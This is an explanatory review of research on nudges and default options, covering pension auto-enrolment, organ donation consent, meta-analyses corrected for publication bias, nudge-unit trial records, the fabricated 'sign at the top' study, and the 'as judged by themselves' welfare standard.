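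One argument against forcing people is that they differ. Korobkin's *Libertarian Welfarism* (2009) gives the example of a rule requiring airbags in all new cars. Some buyers would be better off with the airbags, and others would be better off spending the money on a trip. Even an all-knowing official could not practically write a separate rule for each buyer, so a single rule is bound to harm many people even if it helps many others.

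Whether a default does better than a ban depends on who opts out. Suppose a rule would benefit 80 people by $10 each and harm 20 others by $30 each. A ban would yield a net gain of 800 − 600 = $200. With a default, opting out takes effort worth $1. If the 20 opt out, along with 10 people who would have gained by staying, the net gain is 700 − 30 = $670. But if the 20 opt out and 60 of the 80 give in to temptation and join them, the net gain is only 200 − 80 = $120, and the ban does better. Conly's case for bans is therefore strongest for products like cigarettes, where the people most at risk may be the least likely to respond to a nudge.

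The other reply is that officials make mistakes. Sunstein and Thaler point out that the people who would write the bans also have limited rationality and self-control. If officials choose a bad default, people can at least opt out. Rebonato's objection applies here too, because the option to leave protects only those who use it, and a bad default can do more harm when more people keep it through inertia.

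Sunstein has become more open to bans. When New York City banned trans fats in restaurants, he wrote in the post quoted on Volokh Conspiracy that libertarian paternalists would disapprove. In his later essay, he cites trans fats as a case where strong evidence of harm might justify a ban. He and Conly both judge bans by their effects on people's welfare, but he still starts from a presumption in favour of free choice.

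## Why do defaults work, and how much do they change?

Defaults are the strongest and best-studied kind of nudge. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between people who had to opt in to something and people who had to opt out. The average effect was d = 0.68. Where the outcome was a yes or no, the opt-out groups ended up with the option 27 percentage points more often.

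The results varied widely. In 46 comparisons the default attracted people, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it put people off. Defaults worked better in consumer choices than in environmental ones. *Defaulting Investors Toward Sustainability*, by Hornuf, Merkle and Zeisberger, describes a field experiment in which making a sustainable investment the default raised its share of investors from 23 to 36 per cent. Pension defaults have often had much larger effects, at least in the first year.

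### Automatic enrolment

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary, often with a matching contribution from the employer. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large company that stopped asking new employees to sign up and began enrolling them unless they objected. Participation among new employees rose from 49 to 86 per cent.

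The company set the contribution at 3 per cent of pay and put the money in a low-risk fund. Few employees had picked that combination when they had to choose for themselves. Yet *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that in this and later studies of automatic enrolment, about three-quarters of participants at first kept both the default rate and the default investments.

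### Effort, advice or loss aversion

Economists and psychologists have three main explanations for why defaults work. Leaving a default takes effort now and brings benefits later, so people with present bias put it off. People may also read the default as advice from someone who knows better. Or they may treat it as something they already have, so loss aversion makes them reluctant to give it up.

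Madrian and Shea found good evidence that employees treat a default as advice. After the switch to automatic enrolment, employees who had not been subject to it also moved their investments towards the default fund. This took effort, so inertia cannot explain it. But they did not move their contribution rates towards the default of 3 per cent. People seem to take a default as advice mainly when they are unsure of the answer, and most employees know more about their household budget than about funds.

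Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, designed an experiment to separate the explanations. They offered a savings account to 949 employees in Afghanistan. A lottery set each employee's default contribution at 0 or 5 per cent of salary, and the employer's match at 0, 25 or 50 per cent of what the employee saved. Employees with the 5 per cent default were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute, about the same effect as a 50 per cent match.

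Because employees knew about the lottery, they had little reason to treat the default as advice. They could also change it easily by texting the human resources department. Text message reminders made no significant difference, but a financial consultation did get people to switch, especially the part that calculated how much they would save at different contribution rates. Employees with more present bias were more likely to stay with their default. Blumenstock and colleagues concluded that people kept putting off the decision because they found it hard to work out how much to save.

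American evidence also points to delay. In a survey described in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, 68 per cent of employees thought they saved too little and 24 per cent planned to save more, but only 3 per cent did so in the following months. Forgetfulness does not seem to be the main reason. Carroll and colleagues analysed a survey sent to employees who had not joined their company's plan and found that 3.3 per cent of those who answered enrolled within four months, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who did not. Only 123 people answered, so this is a weak test of reminders.

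Loss aversion is harder to isolate. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in studies where people were likely to see the default as the status quo, and in those where it looked like a recommendation, but these studies also differed in other ways. The experiment in Afghanistan did not test loss aversion separately, so loss aversion could explain some of the effect that remained after the lottery.

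### Save More Tomorrow

Automatic enrolment at 3 per cent gets people into a pension plan but leaves many of them saving too little. Save More Tomorrow, which ties higher contributions to future pay rises, was meant to solve this problem. Thaler and Benartzi reported in 2004 that a financial adviser at the first company to try the programme offered it to employees who had refused to save more immediately. Seventy-eight per cent of them joined, and 80 per cent of those who joined were still in the programme after the fourth pay rise.

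Companies later made such increases the default, a practice called auto-escalation. Benartzi, Thaler and a colleague reported in 2013 that about 85 per cent of employees accepted the increases when they had to opt out, compared with about 25 per cent when they had to opt in. At nearly all the companies, however, their data ended before the first increase was due, so they could see who had opted out in advance but not whose contributions rose.

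### What remains after people change jobs

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, examined what happened later at nine American companies that introduced automatic enrolment, auto-escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. At each company, they compared employees hired in the year after the change with those hired in the year before, about 118,000 people in all.

Earlier studies mostly followed people who stayed at the same company. Choi and colleagues also included people who left, the money they withdrew, and any employer contributions they lost by leaving early. For each person, they then calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the same amount.

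Suppose an employee earns $40,000 a year and would not have joined the pension plan herself. Her employer enrols her at 3 per cent of pay, so she saves $1,200 in her first year. The employer adds $600, which she can keep only if she stays for three years. She leaves after one year and withdraws her savings. A study of first-year contributions would show that automatic enrolment raised her savings by 3 per cent of pay, but none of that money is still in a pension.

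The full calculation put the average increase in saving from automatic enrolment and auto-escalation at 0.6 per cent of income, compared with 2.6 per cent in a calculation based on first-year contributions and an 85 per cent acceptance rate for auto-escalation. For someone earning $40,000, that is $240 a year rather than $1,040. The increase averaged 0.6 per cent of income where companies introduced automatic enrolment alone, 0.2 per cent where they added auto-escalation to existing automatic enrolment, and 0.8 per cent where they introduced both together.

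Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the decline:

- Employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up.
- Many employees refused the increases. In a larger sample of 21 companies, only 43 per cent accepted the first one, and by the third only 29 per cent did.
- Many left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions.
- People who left took out 42 per cent of the money in their accounts as cash.

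Nine companies are a small sample, and others may do better. At plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 63 per cent of employees accepted auto-escalation after a year. When Choi and colleagues assumed acceptance rates as high as Vanguard's, the estimated effect of introducing both policies together rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of income, still far below the early estimates.

In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2025), Taha Choukhmane reached a similar conclusion using data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British survey. He found that automatic enrolment produced large gains after 12 months but only modest ones after 36, though it did make savings more equal. He also estimated that people behave as if changing their contribution cost them about $250. Earlier estimates were in the thousands of dollars, but he argues that they were too high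 because someone who fails to join a plan this year can make up for it by saving more later.

The findings suggest that policymakers should pay more attention to what happens when people change jobs. Choi and colleagues propose making it harder to withdraw money from an old employer's plan, and letting people carry a high contribution rate over to their next job. The first would restrict what people can do with their savings, so it goes beyond a nudge.

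### Do people borrow more when they save more?

Automatic enrolment reduces take-home pay, so people might borrow to make up the difference. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024) studied this in Britain in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*. Over the first 41 months, each month of automatic enrolment added £33 to £39 to an average employee's pension savings and £7 to unsecured debts such as overdrafts and personal loans. New debt therefore offset about a fifth of the extra saving.

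Enrolled employees also became slightly more likely to have a mortgage. This is harder to interpret, because a mortgage is a debt but usually buys a house. Enrolled employees defaulted on fewer loans and their credit scores rose modestly, so there was little sign that the policy had pushed people into financial trouble.

*Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of civilian employees of the US Army, found no significant increase in debt, excluding car loans and first mortgages. After four years, automatic enrolment had raised the employees' total contributions by 4.1 per cent of one year's salary. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since the British one was much larger and its estimate of the extra debt falls within the American study's margin of error.

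### Automatic enrolment in law

The US law SECURE 2.0 requires most 401(k) plans set up after 29 December 2022 to enrol employees automatically and raise their contributions over time, unless the employees opt out. The requirement took effect for plan years starting in 2025. According to Choi and colleagues, ten states had also passed laws requiring employers without a 401(k) plan to enrol employees in individual retirement accounts.

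Britain, Italy, New Zealand, Poland and Turkey have introduced national automatic enrolment. Lithuania also introduced it but abolished it in 2026. Baltic Finance Center's *Designing better pensions* (2026) criticises that decision, noting that automatic enrolment can raise participation above 90 per cent, about twice the level in countries where people have to opt in. Given the American findings, participation alone is a poor measure of success, although how much of the gain fades will depend on how easily people can withdraw their savings.

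When Germany began automatically enrolling low earners in its public pension system, most of them opted out. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (2026) that participation still rose by 23 percentage points. The default had less effect when the incentive to save was low, the options were simple and opting out was easy.

### Organ donation

The most famous chart on defaults comes from a 2003 article by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, which compared consent to organ donation in 11 European countries. In the four countries where people had to register as donors, between 4 and 28 per cent had consented. In the seven where the law presumed consent unless people objected, the figures ran from 86 to almost 100 per cent. Jachimowicz and colleagues think these results influenced several countries that later switched to presumed consent, including Chile, Uruguay and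 Wales.

Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, criticises the psychologist Dan Ariely for describing the chart's figures as the percentage of people "who are willing to donate their organs". Under presumed consent, the figures are the percentage who have not objected, including people who have never thought about it.

Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 Americans imagined moving to a new state. The share who agreed to donate was 42 per cent when the default was not to be a donor, 82 per cent when the default was to be one, and 79 per cent when there was no default. Changing the answer took only one click, so physical effort can hardly explain the gap. The result also suggests that an opt-in system misses many people who would agree if someone asked them, although agreeing in an imaginary situation is easier than signing a real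 form.

The difference in donations was much smaller than the difference in consent. After allowing for religion, education and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of 16 per cent. Even this estimate may be too high, because countries that presume consent may differ from others in ways it doesn't account for.

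Rates of registered consent and donation differ because consent is only one step towards a transplant. The person has to die in circumstances that keep the organs usable, and a hospital has to identify the donor in time. In most countries, doctors also ask the family, whose refusal usually prevents the donation.

Suppose 100 people die in circumstances that allow organ donation. Under an opt-in system, 20 of them had registered as donors, and 18 of their families agree to donation. Of the other 80 families, 40 agree, which makes 58 donors. The country then switches to presumed consent and nobody opts out, so the share counted as consenting rises from 20 to 100 per cent. But families learn nothing from this about what their relatives wanted, because nobody had to state a choice. If 60 of the 100 families agree, the number of donors rises only from 58 to 60.

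The 2019 review *Does changing defaults save lives?* described presumed consent as one of many factors that affect donation and stressed investment in the medical services that recover and transplant organs. Following countries that switched to presumed consent is a better test of its effect than comparing countries with different defaults. In 2024 Mattea Dallacker and colleagues did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, and found that the switch did not increase the rate of deceased donors. A government that wants more transplants therefore can't rely on changing the default.

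### When to set a default and when to make people choose

A designer can also set no default and require everyone to choose. Carroll and colleagues studied a financial company that did this by accident. Until November 1997, its new employees had to hand in a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan, and only 5 per cent failed to do so. The company then replaced the form with a telephone line that employees could call to join.

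After three months, 69 per cent of the employees who had to fill in the form had enrolled, compared with 41 per cent of those who had to call. The telephone group took about 30 months to reach 69 per cent. After 42 months the gap had shrunk to 5 percentage points, so requiring a choice mainly made people act sooner. The company changed other features of the plan at the same time, but Carroll and colleagues believe these changes narrowed the gap by making joining more attractive.

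They also built a mathematical model in which the best approach depends on how much people differ and how strongly they procrastinate. A simplified example shows why.

Suppose choosing a savings rate takes effort worth $50. Each month, an employee loses $1 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between her actual rate and her best one. Every employee stays for two years and has a β of 0.5, so she gives future costs half the weight of immediate ones.

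- **A gap of 1 point** costs $24 over two years, so it is not worth spending $50 of effort to fix.
- **A gap of 6 points** costs $36 a month. Choosing today costs $50, but choosing next month seems to cost only 0.5 × (50 + 36) = $43. She puts it off, makes the same comparison the next month, and ends up losing $864.
- **A gap of 12 points** costs $144 a month. Waiting now seems to cost 0.5 × (50 + 144) = $97, so she chooses today.

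A default therefore does the most harm to people for whom it is bad, but not bad enough to make them act. The table shows the average cost per employee over two years at three companies whose employees have different needs.

| Employees' best savings rates | Default of 6% | Default of 0% | Required choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 5%, half 7% | $24 | $888 | $50 |
| Half 0%, half 12% | $864 | $25 | $50 |
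| One-third each 0%, 6% and 12% | $576 | $305 | $50 |

When employees are similar, a default in the middle suits nearly everyone. At the second company, a default of zero is better because it suits half the employees and is bad enough for the others that they switch at once. At the third company, any default would leave some people stuck far from their best rate, so the employer should require everyone to choose.

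The second company is also a counterexample to Sunstein and Thaler's rule of thumb that the best default is the one the fewest people leave. Nobody leaves the 6 per cent default, yet it is the most expensive of the three policies, while the cheapest is the default of zero, which half the employees leave.

The example assumes more procrastination than most studies find. If β were 0.82, the average estimate for money, employees would act whenever the gap was more than about 3 points, and a poorly chosen default would do less damage. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the effort of choosing also varies from day to day, so people sometimes have a good reason to wait, and requiring a choice prevents them from doing so.

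The best default also depends on why people stay with it. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) compared explanations including procrastination, inattention and the effort of opting out, and found that they led to different recommendations. For example, a deadline can help people who are merely procrastinating, but if opting out really is a lot of trouble, making everyone choose puts them all through it.

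Requiring a choice also assumes that people know what is good for them. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption is more realistic for savings rates than for investments. When one survey asked employees how much they should ideally save, the average answer was 14 per cent of pay, close to what many financial experts recommend. But employees often make poor investment choices. An employer could require new staff to choose a contribution rate, and put the money in a default fund unless they pick another.

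## How large are the effects of nudges once all trials are counted?

Government nudge units rarely get to change a default. Most of their nudges are letters, emails or text messages that remind people of a deadline or explain a form more simply. In the most complete record of nudge-unit trials, these nudges raised the share of people who did what the sender wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The effects published in academic journals are much larger, mainly because trials with small effects often go unpublished.

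### The published average

The best-known attempt to average the research on nudges is *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), which covered about 2.1 million people. After the researchers corrected errors in their data, the average effect was d = 0.43 across 447 results from 212 publications. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average nudged person did more of the desired behaviour than about 67 per cent of the control groups.

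Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, such as its default or the order of the options, had larger effects than those that gave people information or helped them carry out a plan. Effects were largest for food choices.

Mertens and colleagues also found that small studies reported bigger effects than large ones, a common sign of publication bias. Results varied so widely that the researchers expected about 15 per cent of nudges to backfire. They calculated that the average effect would drop to 0.08 if publication bias were severe, but they thought the data only partly supported that assumption and kept 0.43 as their main result.

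### Correcting for missing studies

Statisticians can look for signs of unreported trials in gaps among the reported ones, though they can't count them. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by averaging many statistical models, giving most weight to those that best predict the data.

Some of these models estimate how much more likely a statistically significant result is to appear in print, and adjust for the results that seem to be missing. Others look at how the reported effects change with the standard error, a measure of how far a study's result could be off by chance. Suppose that studies with a standard error of 0.3 report an average effect of 0.65, and those with a standard error of 0.1 report 0.25. A straight line through these two points is:

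d = 0.05 + 2 × standard error

A perfectly precise study would have a standard error of zero, so the line implies a true effect of 0.05.

The full method cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04, with a 95 per cent probability that the true average lies between 0 and 0.14.

| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | Average d after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 |
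| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The data in this article fitted an average effect of zero and an average other than zero about equally well. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it differed from zero. The evidence for a zero average was firmer for information and assistance. But effects varied within all three types of nudge, so some nudges may work even where the average is zero. The article's title is easy to misread as saying that nudges do nothing, and in a later blog post, *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues wrote that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in it.

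Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections on the same data:

- Estimating how strongly a result's chance of publication depends on its significance gave an average of −0.01.
- Counting only studies large enough to detect a typical effect reliably gave 0.07.
- Adding an imaginary negative result to balance each small study with an unusually large positive one gave 0.08.

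They named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their conclusion.

Some methods of correcting for publication bias can correct too much. They treat larger effects in small studies as a sign of selective publication, but a small study may test a stronger nudge, such as a conversation instead of a letter. A complete record of trials, published or not, avoids this problem.

### Every trial from two nudge units

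In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained a record of all trials run by two nudge units in the United States. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with federal agencies, and the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. DellaVigna and Linos compared these units' trials with trials from academic journals, excluding defaults and financial incentives from both groups.

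| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 243 |
| People | 505,337 | 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication explains about 70 per cent of the gap between the effects reported in journals and those found in all the trials run by two nudge units, and that small samples made the problem worse. Suppose a trial has 484 people in each group, and 26 per cent of the control group act without a nudge. The result is significant by the usual test only if the groups differ by at least 5.5 percentage points. A nudge that adds 1.4 points can pass this test only by luck, and the published effect will then be at least 3.9 times the true one. With 10,006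 people in each group and 17.2 per cent acting without a nudge, a difference of about 1 point is enough.

An earlier version of the study, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), found direct signs of selective publication. The strongest result passed the test for statistical significance by a modest margin in nine of the journal papers and failed by a similar margin in only two. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers wrote up and published only about 10 per cent of trials with no significant result.

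Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. The journal trials more often involved meeting people face to face, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails and had less freedom in what they tested. Academic expertise does not seem to explain the gap. The Behavioural Insights Team designed its trials without academics and got an average increase of 1.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the federal trials in which university researchers took part.

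DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the nudge units' results. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. Nudge practitioners came much closer, with a median of 1.95 points. An official who knows only the published research will probably expect too large an effect and may run a trial too small to detect the real one.

An increase of 1.4 percentage points is still worth having, because changing the wording of a letter costs almost nothing. If a city writes to 100,000 people, about 1,400 more of them will respond. The figure may understate what nudge units can achieve, because it excludes defaults and because it is an average of every version tested, whereas an agency can go on to use only the best one. The figure does not show whether the extra 1,400 people are better off for responding.

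### Can one average describe all nudges?

The journal average has problems besides selective publication. In *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) looked up the studies with the largest effects. The top three results all came from one experiment with bananas in a Swedish supermarket. A researcher dressed as an employee stopped shoppers on their way to the bananas and gave them one of several messages. Among shoppers told that the eco-labelled bananas cost no more than competing brands without labels, eco-labelled bananas made up 76 per cent of banana sales, compared with 25 per cent in the control condition.

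So many shoppers are unlikely to have changed their minds because of something they could read on the price tag. The experiment also had no random control group, and the researchers instead compared these shoppers' purchases with the previous week's sales. The fourth-largest effect came from a study by Brian Wansink, a food researcher who left Cornell University after it found he had committed misconduct, including falsifying data. DellaVigna and Linos responded by rechecking the 37 largest effects. Without the problematic studies, the average effect in the journal studies fell from 8.7 to 6.4 percentage points, still more than four times the nudge units' average.

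Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Meaningless Means #1*, that an average means little when the studies behind it have little in common. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the largest effect on food choices (d = 3.08) came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta on days when they were served bigger portions. The most negative effect (d = −0.24) came from an online experiment in which people ordering from an imaginary menu chose vegetarian dishes less often when those dishes had their own section.

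The average of these two effects is 1.42, which would not help anyone who runs a cafeteria or designs a menu. Barbara Rolls, who ran the pasta study, told the bloggers that it did not involve nudging.

Maier and colleagues defended averages in *Rejoinder* with another example from the same data. A study of 46 teenagers found that text messages reminding them to go to bed had no significant effect on how long they slept, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 white participants, which was d = 1.18. Maier and colleagues recommend pulling surprising results like this towards the average for similar nudges, which reduces this one to 0.07. A school considering the same messages would be wiser to expect 0.07 than 1.18. An average can therefore help check a small study, though it cannot replace good evidence about the nudge in question.

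*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a 2026 post on the blog Replication Index, disputes the near-zero averages because the main corrections assume that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve. About 91 per cent of the reported effects are positive, and many of them are small. A bell curve centred near zero fits this pattern only if many negative results went unreported. But the published results would look much the same if few nudges backfire, most do very little, and some do a lot, so the data alone cannot determine which explanation is right.

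The post also calculates that the average true effect among only those nudges that work in the intended direction is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These figures overstate the benefit a designer should expect, because they exclude nudges that backfire. If half of all nudges had an effect of 0.4 and the other half had an effect of −0.4, the average for the successful half would be 0.4, but a designer who couldn't tell in advance which nudges would work should expect no benefit.

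### Later reviews

Reviews since 2022 have also found that average effects shrink after correction for publication bias. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 838 effects from 269 meta-analyses on health, finance and sustainability. The correction reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063, which is small but clearly above zero. However, the review also covered financial incentives and boosts, which build people's decision-making skills, so the result does not describe nudges alone.

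The corrected effects also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.129, about twice their average. If they follow a bell curve, about three in ten are negative. Kaiser and colleagues could not explain most of this variation.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 results from 91 field studies. The interventions were meant to get people to save energy, recycle, drive less and so on without paying them. The average improvement was d = 0.093 before correction and zero after it, and the method gave a 98 per cent probability that the true average is exactly zero.

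That confidence depends almost entirely on one model, which fits a straight line to effects and standard errors as in the example above. When Hardaker and colleagues left out models of this kind, the average was 0.064 and the evidence did not clearly favour either side. The evidence was also inconclusive for the 11 results they classed as nudges rather than as information, appeals or comparisons with other people.

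Even large trials are often too small to detect the effects of nudges reliably. Among studies with more than 500 people in each group, the average effect before correction was d = 0.028. A trial needs about 40,100 people to reliably detect an effect of that size, and only 8 of the 17 results from these studies came from samples that large.

The evidence on food nudges is also weakened by the poor quality of the studies. A review of 36 earlier reviews, quoted in the blog post *“Belief in the law of small numbers”* (2025), found that most of the original studies were poor or at high risk of bias. It rated only one of the 36 reviews as high quality.

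### Why effects fail to carry over

Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a successful nudge will work on different people in a different place. They compare nudges to a sleeping pill. A pill with the same average effect as nudges might give a patient 8 more minutes of sleep a night. But if its effects varied as much as those of nudges, it could add as much as 108 minutes or take away 92, and the patient couldn't know which to expect.

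Some of the variation in published results comes from poor research methods. Szaszi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of preregistered nudge studies in which the average effect was d = 0.23, about half the uncorrected average of 0.43. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

The effects of nudges depend on the circumstances. A letter about paying taxes worked better when a tax officer delivered it in person than when it came by post. In one study of bowel examinations, patients who received an appointment by post were less likely to attend than patients who had to book their own.

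There are too many such circumstances to test them all. Szaszi and colleagues list eight that can affect how well a default works, including how much people care about the decision and how easily they can change it. Any two or more of these can also interact. For example, a more noticeable message may help only people who are distracted. With eight factors, the number of possible interactions is:

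2⁸ − 8 − 1 = 247

Szaszi and colleagues recommend that researchers run large trials that vary the factors most likely to change a nudge's effect, instead of testing one version in one place. Until researchers do this, a government that borrows a nudge from another country should retest it before relying on it.

### Energy reports and reminders

A nudge with a very small standardised effect can still save a lot of energy if it reaches millions of homes. One example is the home energy report, a letter that compares a household's energy use with that of similar neighbours. Mertens and colleagues cite a trial by the economist Hunt Allcott with more than 600,000 American households, in which the reports reduced energy use by an average of 2 per cent. If the standard deviation of energy use between households is half the average, then d = 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, which equals the corrected average that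 Maier and colleagues found for all nudges.

Home energy reports became less effective as they spread. Allcott (2015) examined 111 trials with 8.6 million households and found that results from the first ten sites had been too optimistic. Power companies in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the reports, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also started with the households that used the most energy, which had more to cut. The early trials were large and well run, but their participants were not typical, and this explains the decline, rather than publication bias.

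Allcott and Todd Rogers found in 2014 that when households stopped receiving reports after two years, the savings faded by only 10 to 20 per cent a year.

Vaccination reminders also have small but fairly dependable effects. In a trial with 689,693 customers of Walmart pharmacies in the United States, reported in 2022, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 22 sets of text messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccine. Over three months, the messages raised the share of customers vaccinated at the pharmacies by an average of 2.0 percentage points, from about 29 per cent. The most effective messages told people that a flu shot was waiting for them and went out on more than one day.

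Reminders to apply for college aid did worse. In earlier trials, text messages from local organisations had helped American students enrol or stay in college. Kelli Bird and colleagues then tested two much larger campaigns, one national and one run by a state, which together reached more than 800,000 students. They reported in 2021 that the campaigns had no effect on how many students received aid or enrolled in college. Changing the wording or timing of the messages made no difference, nor did offering individual advice.

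The students may have paid less attention to a distant sender than to an organisation they knew. The task was also harder, because applying for aid means filling in a long form about the family's finances, while getting a flu shot takes a few minutes at a shop the customer already uses. A reminder helps people who have forgotten a task but does little for those who find it too difficult.

### The "sign at the top" study

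One of the most famous nudges turned out to rest on fabricated data. People usually sign a form at the bottom to confirm that what they have written is true. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman argued in a paper that people would be more honest if they signed at the top, before filling in the form.

The paper described two laboratory experiments and one field experiment. In the field experiment, a car insurer asked customers to report their mileage. Customers who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 10 per cent more than those who signed at the bottom. Because driving more can raise premiums, the higher figures looked like evidence of honesty. Several government agencies adopted the idea.

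In 2020 the five researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect in five new experiments with 4,559 people, or in a preregistered repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people. They also released the original insurance data, and in 2021 Data Colada published evidence that someone had made up the mileage figures. Normally, many drivers cover a moderate distance in a year and few cover a very long one. In this file, customers were about as likely to have driven 45,000 miles as 15,000, and none had driven more than 50,000.

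The journal retracted the paper within weeks. Ariely, who had supplied the insurance data, denied fabricating them. He said in 2024 that an investigation by Duke University, where he works, had found no evidence that he knowingly used false data.

The bloggers also had doubts about Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School who studied honesty. They alerted Harvard to evidence of fraud in four studies she had co-authored (Simmons, 2024, *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*). One of these was a laboratory experiment from the 2012 paper, so the paper contained two sets of suspect data from different sources. Harvard's internal investigation found that her research relied on falsified data (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Harvard put her on leave in 2023 and revoked her tenure in 2025.

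Gino denies misconduct and sued both Harvard and the bloggers in 2023. The court dismissed her claims against the bloggers first, and in November 2026 Judge Myong Joun dismissed her remaining claims against Harvard. In his view, "no reasonable jury" could find that Harvard had revoked her tenure dishonestly or without a reasonable basis (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*). But he did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

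Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that Gino has asked the judge to revive her breach of contract claim. Harvard is suing her for defamation, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset in her defence, and has asked the court to penalise her for allegedly destroying evidence. Both matters were still pending at the end of November 2026.

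Fraud probably explains only a small part of the inflated averages. The meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues originally included 11 papers by Wansink and one by Ariely, but also reported results without Wansink's studies. In *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he was more concerned about the other 200 or so papers, where researchers had an incentive to report whichever results were statistically significant.

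## How can a designer know what is good for the people being steered?

Researchers can count how many people a nudge influences, but they can't tell from that count whether those people are better off. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein wrote that designers should aim to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". By this standard, people's own views on how much they should save or eat determine whether a nudge has made them better off, even if the designer disagrees.

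The standard works well for people who know what they want. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his pills but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him text messages, and he is glad to get them. The standard also works for people who want help with self-control. Another example is Ted, who wishes he had never started smoking. The gruesome pictures on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits.

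Mary is a harder case. Her employer enrols her in a cheap Bronze health plan with limited cover, and she is happy with it, but she would also have been happy if enrolled in the expensive Gold plan. Sunstein admits that the standard can't be used to decide between the two plans, although it would rule out a plan that Mary disliked. To decide between them, he would look directly at her welfare or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose. This is a large concession, because the original case for nudging relied on people often having no settled preference.

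The British economist Robert Sugden doubted that many people would, like Ted, admit to a problem with self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 per cent said they had one. But his question mentioned eating, smoking, drinking and saving all at once, so someone who agreed because she spends too much may not want anyone to influence what she eats.

### Which judgement counts?

People's judgements of what they want can change within a day. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack for delivery a week later. Even when the delivery time was the same, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than workers who chose just after lunch. Hunger may have clouded the afternoon group's judgement, or the workers who had just eaten may have forgotten how good a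 Mars bar tastes when they are hungry.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) raises the same problem about the mugs at Simon Fraser University, which sellers valued at $7.12 and choosers at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

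A designer could ask people whether they approve of a nudge after it has affected them, instead of before. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings puts him off. He would have rejected the warnings in advance, but he now approves of them and can't imagine why anyone would phone while driving. Relying on later approval favours any nudge strong enough to change people's minds, and Sunstein himself recalls how Orwell's defeated hero loves Big Brother at the end of *1984*, though the approach seems harmless in Jonathan's case.

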